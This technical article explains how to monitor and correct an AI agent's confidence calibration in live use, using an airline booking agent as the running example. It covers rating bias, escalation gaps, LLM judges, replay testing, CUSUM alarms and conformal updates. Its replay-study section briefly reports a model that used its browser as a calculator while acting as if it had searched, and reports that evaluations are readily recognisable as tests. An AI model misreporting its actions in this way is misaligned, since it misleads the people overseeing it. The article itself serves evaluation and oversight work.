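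Mendral's table is rare direct evidence about an agent's confidence in live use. But the company has no benchmark result for the same agent, so the table can't show whether calibration changed between test and deployment.

### Users who rate are not typical

Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 sessions at confidence 0.9 and 800 succeed. Customers rate 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures, and every rating is accurate.

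| | Sessions | Ratings | Weight of each rating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 800 | 16 | 1/0.02 = 50 | 800 |
| Failure | 200 | 20 | 1/0.10 = 10 | 200 |
| Success rate | 80% | 44% | | 80% |

The raw ratings make the agent look overconfident by 0.46, when the true gap is 0.10. Inverse-probability weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being given, recovers the true success rate because each rated success stands for 50 successes and each rated failure for ten failures. With so few ratings, chance alone could put the weighted estimate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, even if the airline knows exactly how often successes and failures get rated.

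In practice the airline doesn't know the rating rates, and it can't work them out from the ratings. All of the following would produce the same 16 positive and 20 negative ratings:

| True success rate | Share of successes rated | Share of failures rated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested whether grouping sessions by topic helps correct selection bias. They took a public set of model answers scored by GPT-4 and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as success, which gave a true success rate of 62.5%. They simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised it to 38%, still about 25 points too low, because unhappy users responded more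 often within every topic.

Their own method adds the assumptions that users typically rate about 7% of good answers and rate bad answers about 2.5 times as often. It estimated the rate at 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeated simulations, the interval always contained the true rate but was typically 40 points wide.

The simulation favoured the method, since the simulated rating rates for good answers also averaged 7%. When users responded equally often to good and bad answers within a topic, the raw ratings were off by 2.5 points and the method by 12.5. The number of people who click each button in a feedback channel depends on both rating habits and answer quality, although Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can read the assumed values from any such channel. In the airline example, negative ratings outnumber positive ones by 1.25 to 1, but a failure is five times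 as likely as a success to get a rating.

They also cite a live system whose raw ratings indicated 34% quality when the "true" figure was 83%. The source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a technical disclosure that shares an author with their paper. The 83% is itself a corrected estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for the size of the bias.

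The dependable way to learn rating rates is to have people grade a random sample of sessions, whether or not customers rated them. If the airline audits 200 of the 1,000 sessions, it will find about 160 successes and 40 failures, of which customers rated only about seven. That is too few to estimate the rating rates, but the audit alone gives a success rate of 80%, give or take 6 points. Ratings become more useful when the airline can pool many months of audits and customers' rating habits stay stable.

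### Tasks the agent never finished

The airline's rule sends requests below 0.8 to an employee, so the log shows how the employee did on them, not how the agent would have done. This is the selective labels problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates it with fraud detection, where a company may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase.

Suppose the agent gives 300 requests a week a confidence of 0.6 and sends them to employees. The log would be the same whether the agent would have succeeded on 60% of them or 85%. At 85%, the airline is paying employees to do work that the agent could have done alone. A calibrator fitted to tasks above 0.8 will still produce a number for these requests, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this extrapolation may be wrong. Mendral has the same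 problem, because an agent that opens fixes only at 90 or above creates almost no merge record for lower confidence.

When a model's decisions change the outcomes it is supposed to predict, the remedy is to decide a small share of cases at random. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes this approach for fraud models at the payments company Stripe. The random decisions let a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next.

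The airline could let the agent complete a random 5% of the requests that would normally go to an employee, limited to reversible changes. Or the agent could prepare its changes without carrying them out, and an expert could grade them. This second approach protects customers, but it can't show how a customer would have answered the agent's questions.

These tasks need weights too. Say that 1,000 requests arrive in a week:

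| Confidence | Requests | Share checked at random | Checked | Successful | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 700 | 10% | 70 | 63 | 10 |
| Below 0.8 | 300 | 5% | 15 | 9 | 20 |

Pooling the 85 checked requests gives a success rate of 85%, but weighting them gives 63 × 10 + 9 × 20 = 810 successes in 1,000 requests, or 81%. The low-confidence estimate is based on nine successes out of 15, which are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 80%. The airline would have to collect results for about ten weeks to narrow that estimate to 8 points either way.

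High-confidence tasks also need random checks, since customers don't notice every failure. Companies often prefer to check the tasks that look riskiest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an AI system's confidence to choose which decisions a person reviews, and its limits on errors hold even if the confidence is badly calibrated. Tasks chosen that way will fail more often than tasks overall. The airline can still use these audits to measure calibration if it logs each task's chance of being audited and keeps that chance above zero.

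Some agents decide for themselves when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models this decision as a threshold on the agent's estimated chance of being correct. It finds that language models set different thresholds, and that model size has no consistent effect on them. Replacing the model can therefore change which tasks are missing from the log, even if the new model is no more accurate.

An employee may also step in partway through a task. Suppose that out of 100 tasks at confidence 0.8, the agent completes 70 correctly and ten wrongly alone, and an employee helps with the other 20, 18 of which succeed. Leaving out the 20 gives a success rate of 87.5%, counting final results gives 88%, and counting every intervention as a failure gives 70%. The agent is underconfident by the first two measures and overconfident by the third. To decide which tasks to leave unsupervised, the airline should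 have an expert review a random sample of the 20 and judge whether the agent would have failed alone.

Even a good estimate for these tasks isn't enough to set the threshold. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that an escalation rate doesn't measure what happens to the escalated cases. If employees get only 65% of the difficult rebookings right, an agent that succeeds on 60% of them is closer to matching the employees than the threshold of 0.8 suggests.

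### Correcting a judge's errors

A language model can grade every session, so its verdicts have none of the gaps described above, but they do contain errors. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, and reports a success rate of 69%. The earlier correction for grading error gives the true rate:

(0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70

The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they wouldn't at other success rates. If the judge reported 83%, the true rate would be 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction also requires a judge that passes good runs more often than bad ones. The τ-bench rule did not meet this condition when Zhou and colleagues compared it with participants' own judgments.

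Since people have to grade some sessions to reveal the judge's error rates, the airline might wonder why it needs the judge at all. Say that a person and the judge both grade 200 random sessions, and the judge alone grades another 1,000. With the error rates above, the 95% margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| The person's 200 verdicts alone | ±6.4 points |
| The judge's 1,000 verdicts, corrected | ±7.8 points |
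| Both combined | ±4.9 points |

The corrected judge does worse than the person alone because the correction uses the 200 verdicts only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores the evidence they give about the success rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge that grades good and bad runs equally well must be right at least 85% of the time, or it won't beat the same number of human verdicts at any success rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time beats them only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%, which excludes the reliable, high-confidence tasks that the airline most wants to leave to its agent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users compare pairs of answers, was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

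Combining the two sources works better. Fiedler gives the formula for one such method, PPI++:

estimate = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

H is the success rate from the person's verdicts on the 200 sessions, J_sample is the judge's rate on those sessions, and J_all is the judge's rate on the larger set. Suppose the person passes 67.5% of the sample, while the judge passes 66% of the sample and 69% of the larger set. The sample probably contained slightly more failures than usual, so the estimate should rise. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the person's. Here it is about 0.57, so the estimate is 67.5 + 0.57 × (69 − 66), or 69.2%. If the judge were useless, λ would be near zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the person's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies a related estimator that, according to Fiedler,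 gives equivalent results for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples.

The combined method goes wrong if the human verdicts are old. Suppose the person graded the 200 sessions last year, when the agent succeeded 80% of the time and the judge would have passed 76% of the sessions. The agent now succeeds 70% of the time, and the judge passes 69% of sessions. The formula gives 0.80 + 0.57 × (0.69 − 0.76) = 0.76 instead of 0.70. The simple correction still gives 0.70, because it assumes only that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The airline should therefore combine the sources when its audits are recent and random, and use the simple correction when it has to rely on older audits.

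The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same outside the graded sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers, using a judge that had identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The graded sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. It calculated margins of error by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from the same paper aren't independent. The airline could also resample whole days to allow for outages.

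Teams should also log the judge's reasons, because a verdict can leave out problems the judge noticed. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge of a food-ordering agent wrote notes about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations. In 114 of these, the notes described a problem with the customer's basket or with confirming the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the judge marked 113 of them as faults of "brand voice". The pass-or-fail result did not depend on the form. A conversation failed only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed.

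Human graders also miss faults. When two people independently read 80 of that agent's conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Anthropic warns that some coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. An audit can therefore overstate an agent's success rate too.

Calibration needs a separate estimate at each confidence level. Spreading 200 audits evenly over five levels leaves only 40 for each, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at a success rate of 70%. The airline's decision depends mostly on success rates near its threshold, so it could audit heavily between 0.7 and 0.9 and lightly elsewhere, then reweight the results using the audit probabilities in its log.

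## Detecting lost calibration and correcting it

Once graded sessions come in, the airline can check whether the agent still succeeds 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and adjust the confidence scores if it doesn't. It can make a first check before any customer uses the agent.

### Trial runs on real requests

The airline takes a random sample of recent requests and gives them to the new agent, with the booking tools set to record each proposed change instead of making it. An expert grades the proposals, and the airline computes the calibration gap in each confidence band. Because the tasks and the grader match live use, this removes two of the usual reasons that calibration differs between benchmark and deployment.

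OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used graders to measure how often the replies contained misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on live traffic. They measured rates of misbehaviour, not confidence, so the study shows only how well a replay predicts a live rate.

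For behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The replay's worst error was on a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2.

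The researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations to find the cause. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. The airline can run the same check by replaying the agent it already uses. If that agent succeeds on 85% of replayed requests but 78% of live ones, the replay overstates its success rate by 7 points, and the new agent's replay score should be lowered by the same amount.

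Tools are the hardest part to replay, since a real booking system changes from hour to hour. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A second model then tried to pick out the real run. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitator had only basic information, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the imitator was also given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. Replays also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of runs on conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of live conversations and a similar share of replays.

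Replaying one reply from a recorded conversation can't show how a six-message rebooking would end, because the customer's later messages were answering a different agent. Full replays suit requests that are complete from the start, such as a refund form. For other requests, the airline can give the new agent a small random share of live requests and have an employee approve every change.

### How many graded sessions it takes

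After release, the airline tracks the size and direction of the calibration gap separately for each confidence band and task type. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages create false confidence when an agent's tasks differ as much as a simple bank reconciliation and a complex audit.

Splitting the data this way leaves few sessions in each cell. If the agent is calibrated at 0.8, the standard error of the success rate over n graded sessions is

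√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4 / √n

With 64 sessions, two standard errors equal 0.10. With fewer, a calibrated agent will often show, by chance, a gap of 0.10 between its confidence and its success rate.

| Gap equal to two standard errors | Graded sessions near 0.8 | Time at 10 a week | Time at 70 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 2 weeks | 2 days |
| 0.10 | 64 | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 week |
| 0.05 | 256 | 6 months | 4 weeks |

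Even these counts are too low for reliable detection. If the true gap is exactly 0.10, the measured gap after 64 sessions will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 140 sessions. An airline that grades ten sessions a week with confidence near 0.8 therefore can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 70% within a month, whatever statistic it uses. Checking five task types separately would take five times as many grades.

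Frequent checks create a different problem, which is false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a team that tests calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly see them within a year. If the daily tests were independent, the team would see about 18 a year on average.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids repeated testing by adding up small discrepancies until they amount to something. After each graded session with confidence c and outcome y, the airline updates a running total S that starts at 0:

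S becomes max(0, S + c − y − k)

The allowance k is a small gap that the airline will tolerate. With c = 0.8 and k = 0.05, a failure raises S by 0.75 and a success lowers it by 0.25. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average change is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05, so S keeps falling back towards 0. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, the average change is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, and an alarm set at 6 goes off after about 6 / 0.15 = 40 sessions.

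| True success rate at confidence 0.8 | Average change in S | Average number of sessions until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.05 | About 1,100 (a false alarm) |
| 70% | +0.05 | About 90 |
| 60% | +0.15 | About 40 |

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook rule of setting k to half the smallest shift the user wants to detect quickly, so k = 0.05 suits a gap of 0.10. Detecting underconfidence requires a second total that adds y − c − k.

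The sum assumes sessions fail independently. Eight failures in a row at confidence 0.8 raise S from 0 to 6, so a single outage can trigger the alarm. The sessions also have to come from random audits, since complaints and ratings over-represent failures.

Franck and colleagues' own chart replaces c − y with a comparison between the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated and the hypothesis that the true odds differ from the forecast odds by a chosen factor. In simulations with one outcome at a time and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chart gave a false alarm after about 230 outcomes on average. When they doubled or halved the true odds, it gave an alarm after 37 or 38. After an alarm, they suggest checking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as the season differ from those in the original data, and whether new kinds of case have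 appeared.

Some alarms don't require graded sessions. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support ticket. One of their monitors compares the mix of options chosen in the model's last 50 decisions with the usual mix. It detected 95–99% of the changes in how often each option was correct that monitors of confidence and of the input text had missed. Such an alarm shows that the traffic has changed, but the airline still has to grade sessions to find out whether calibration has changed too.

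*CURA* (2026) applies cumulative sums within a single run of an agent that operates a computer. It tracks signs such as effort and changes on the screen, and sets its alarm threshold from successful runs. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. The paper finds that the agent's own report is a poor sign of failure, so a rise in these alarms while stated confidence stays level would be a reason to audit sooner.

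### Choosing a correction

When the alarm is real, the simplest repair is a formula that Franck and colleagues use:

c′ = a cᵇ / (a cᵇ + (1 − c)ᵇ)

The number a shifts the log-odds of every confidence by the same amount, and b stretches or compresses them. The confidences don't change when a and b are both 1.

To correct for a single shift, keep b at 1 and fit only a. This is the odds correction for label shift, except that the new success rate comes from graded outcomes. If 42 of 64 graded sessions with a confidence of 0.8 succeeded, a is about 0.48, and the airline has to raise its threshold from 0.80 to about 0.89 to keep the success rate at the threshold at 80%.

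Fitting both a and b is Platt scaling on the log-odds. It can correct an agent whose high confidences are too high and whose low confidences are too low. For the image classifier that Franck and colleagues studied, the fit gave a = 0.89 and b = 0.17, which turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.66 and one of 0.01 into 0.29. But estimating b requires outcomes at different confidence levels. With half the sessions at 0.6 and half at 0.9, about 150 outcomes are enough to estimate b to within ±0.5. If every graded session has a confidence near 0.8, no number of sessions is enough.

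Instead of using a formula, isotonic regression fits a set of steps that never goes down as confidence rises. It merges neighboring confidence levels when their success rates are out of order. Applied to the closed cases in Mendral's table, it would give 55% to every diagnosis with a confidence from 60 to 90, because the large group at 90 had a lower success rate than the groups below it. It would give 94% to those at 100, based on 32 cases. The steps at the ends are the least reliable, since five successes out of five at the highest level would produce a confidence of 100%.

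| Correction | What the airline fits | Rough number of graded outcomes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in log-odds | One number | 60 or more | Misses gaps that differ between high and low confidence |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 150 or more, spread over the range | Wrong if the true curve isn't smooth |
| Isotonic regression | A step for each level the data support | Several hundred | Extreme values where data are thin |
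| Full refit | Weights on many signals from the run | Hundreds to thousands | Fits noise |

Only a full refit can substantially improve the ranking of tasks, because the other methods adjust numbers that the agent has already produced. A refit also takes the most resources, since each graded run needs model calls, tool use and a person's judgment, as *Agentic Confidence Calibration* notes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves that the extra cost of a learned escalation rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled runs, so halving that cost takes four times as many runs. The paper also concludes that improving calibration helps more than using a cleverer rule for deciding when to escalate.

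Retraining may appear to improve an agent's calibration when it has only shifted the agent's confidence up or down. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training lowered an agent's mean confidence per step from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while the success rate was 0.057. Much of the gain in ECE and Brier score came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its confidence also became better at ranking successes above failures, but AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. A team can separate the effect of the shift from the improvement in ranking by applying a single fitted shift to the old agent's confidence, then comparing the old agent with the retrained one.

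*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) avoids refitting. A second model rates the agent's steps, consulting a store of its own past ratings and their outcomes. A language model labels those outcomes in hindsight, so its mistakes enter the store too.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The corrections above wait for someone to decide that calibration has gone wrong. Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold after every outcome instead. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. It normally assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without that assumption by using the update

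α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the error rate that the user will accept, α(t) is a working level, err(t) is 1 when the agent completes a request alone and gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. The airline could use α(t) to set its threshold, so that a lower level sends more requests to employees and a level below zero sends all of them. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, each error lowers the working level by 0.0045 and each request without an error raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine such requests to offset one error.

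The working level can never fall below −γ, because below zero the agent does nothing alone and so can't make the errors that would lower it further. Since the level starts at 0.1, the agent makes at most 0.1T + 21 unsupervised errors over T requests, whatever happens to the customers, the model or the website. The error rate is therefore at most 31% after 100 requests, 12.1% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000.

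Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on daily stock-price volatility. For Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, it stayed near its 90% target, while a fixed version failed badly. The closest application to agents, *Green SARC* (2026), concerns the cost of a run, not its success. Its cost limits, fitted on short conversations, held 98.8% of the time on long ones, above the 90% target, so they rejected work needlessly. Adaptive updates brought the figure back to 90.0%.

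The guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate. If the agent makes 45 errors for 900 ordinary customers and 55 for 100 customers with family bookings, the overall rate is exactly 10%, though more than half of the families got the wrong result. Errors can also cluster within a single day. After 600 requests without an error, the working level has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. If the booking system then breaks and the agent stays confident, it may make 89 errors in a row before the level reaches zero.

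*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the target rate for every possible kind of case without assumptions about the data. Running a separate update for each group can hold that group to the target rate on average over the long run, but the updates adapt slowly for small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that, in a study of Alzheimer's patients, calibrating each group separately left 71% of the high-risk subgroups below the target.

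A larger step size γ makes the threshold respond faster but also jump more, and a constant γ keeps it moving even when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows why some of this movement is unavoidable. Over 10,000 requests with a true error rate of 10%, the number of errors varies by about 30 through chance alone. A rule that forces the total much closer to 1,000 has to depart from the right threshold. Keeping the average error rate only as close to 10% as chance would leave it doesn't require any such departure.

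### Late outcomes and missing ones

If errors surface after 60 days, every method here works with information two months old. The CUSUM alarm for a 60% success rate comes 40 sessions plus 60 days after the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ requests splits the update into τ separate sequences, each with its own starting error. At 1,000 requests a week, 60 days is about 8,600 requests, so the allowance of 21 extra errors grows to about 180,000. The bound would then allow an error on every request for nearly four years. A larger γ shrinks the allowance but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

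El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio of a delay to how long past errors stay informative, although in their simulations this ratio explains some kinds of change better than others. If the airline's task mix shifts every two weeks, a correction based on two-month-old outcomes may shift confidence in the wrong direction. Expert audits within days of a session are therefore more useful than the same number of late complaints. The airline can also report its worst stretch of 100 or 250 outcomes, as El Halabi and Brandt do, because a good overall average can hide a bad period.

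Raising the threshold also makes the selective labels problem worse. After it moves from 0.8 to 0.9, a repair to the booking system may restore the agent's performance on requests between the two, and nobody will notice because the agent no longer handles them. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a similar problem in document search, where a user can confirm the right document only if the system included it in the results. The airline can still give the agent a random share of the excluded requests, but the evidence builds up slowly. If 200 requests a week fall between 0.8 and 0.9, a 5% share yields ten outcomes a week, so collecting the 64 needed to detect a gap of 0.10 takes more than six weeks.

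An automatic update can go wrong even with complete feedback. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a robot failure monitor that adjusts its alarm threshold after deployment. The monitor flagged only 29% of failing episodes by their end when it updated the threshold after every episode. It flagged 94% when it updated after successful episodes only, and false alarms stayed at 8%. Including the failures probably shifted the threshold so that bad runs counted as normal. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for its real robots because five calibration runs are too few to set a 10% threshold.

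### When to start again

Old outcomes describe the agent that produced them. After a change, the airline has to decide which of them still apply.

| What changed | Old outcomes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or its version | Discard for calibration, but keep the requests | Replay the requests with the new model |
| Scaffold or tool interface | Discard for the tasks that use the changed part | Replay those tasks |
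| Language-model judge | Keep human grades, discard the judge's error rates | Have the new judge regrade the human-graded sessions |
| Task mix | Keep | Reweight by task type |
| One type of task became harder | Keep for the other types | Grade recent sessions of that type |

The experiments on carrying a calibrator to a new agent showed that most model changes do little harm but a few do a lot, so the airline needs a fresh sample to tell which kind it has made. Better average accuracy doesn't show that a change is harmless. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise overall accuracy and still break individual cases, and that no single signal predicts which ones. If the replay shows no gap, the airline can keep its old calibrator and go on monitoring.

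*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that even changing a model's settings can break its calibration when the tasks stay the same. It tested eight small language models at different temperatures (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and levels of numerical precision. A provider may alter a cloud model without notice, so *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model's version and replaying recorded cases at each update.

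Replacing the judge can look like a change in the agent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching to a new version of a judge changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version, by 12 to 35 points across three model families. The airline should therefore never replace the judge and the agent in the same week.

### When there are too few grades

If the alarm has sounded or the agent has just changed, and the airline has only a dozen graded sessions, it can raise the threshold or have people review more of the agent's work.

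Saeed and colleagues test candidate thresholds on graded data and accept one only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target. At their 90% confidence level, an airline that tolerates 20% errors could accept a threshold after 4 errors in 40 sessions but not after 3 in 30, although both error rates are 10%. When a monitor detects a shift, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds accepted this way. With a 10% target, its error rate still exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data, and the researchers say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen.

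A stricter threshold also helps only if higher confidence still means fewer errors. In Cao's audit of coding agents, the gap for one model grew as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold also stops the airline from collecting outcomes where it needs them.

With more review, the agent keeps preparing changes and an employee approves or corrects each one, so every change gets graded. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what reviews and errors cost. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $25, the best threshold is 0.8, the same as the airline's.

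An airline's agent might handle 200 requests a week with a confidence of about 0.85. If the agent is calibrated, letting it act alone costs an average of 0.15 × $25 = $3.75 a request, so reviewing every request at $5 wastes $1.25 each, or $250 a week. If it succeeds only 65% of the time, acting alone costs $8.75 a request, and skipping the review wastes $750 a week. Review is therefore cheaper if the airline thinks the chance of such overconfidence is above one in four. Reviewing all 200 requests would also give the airline the 64 grades it needs within three days.
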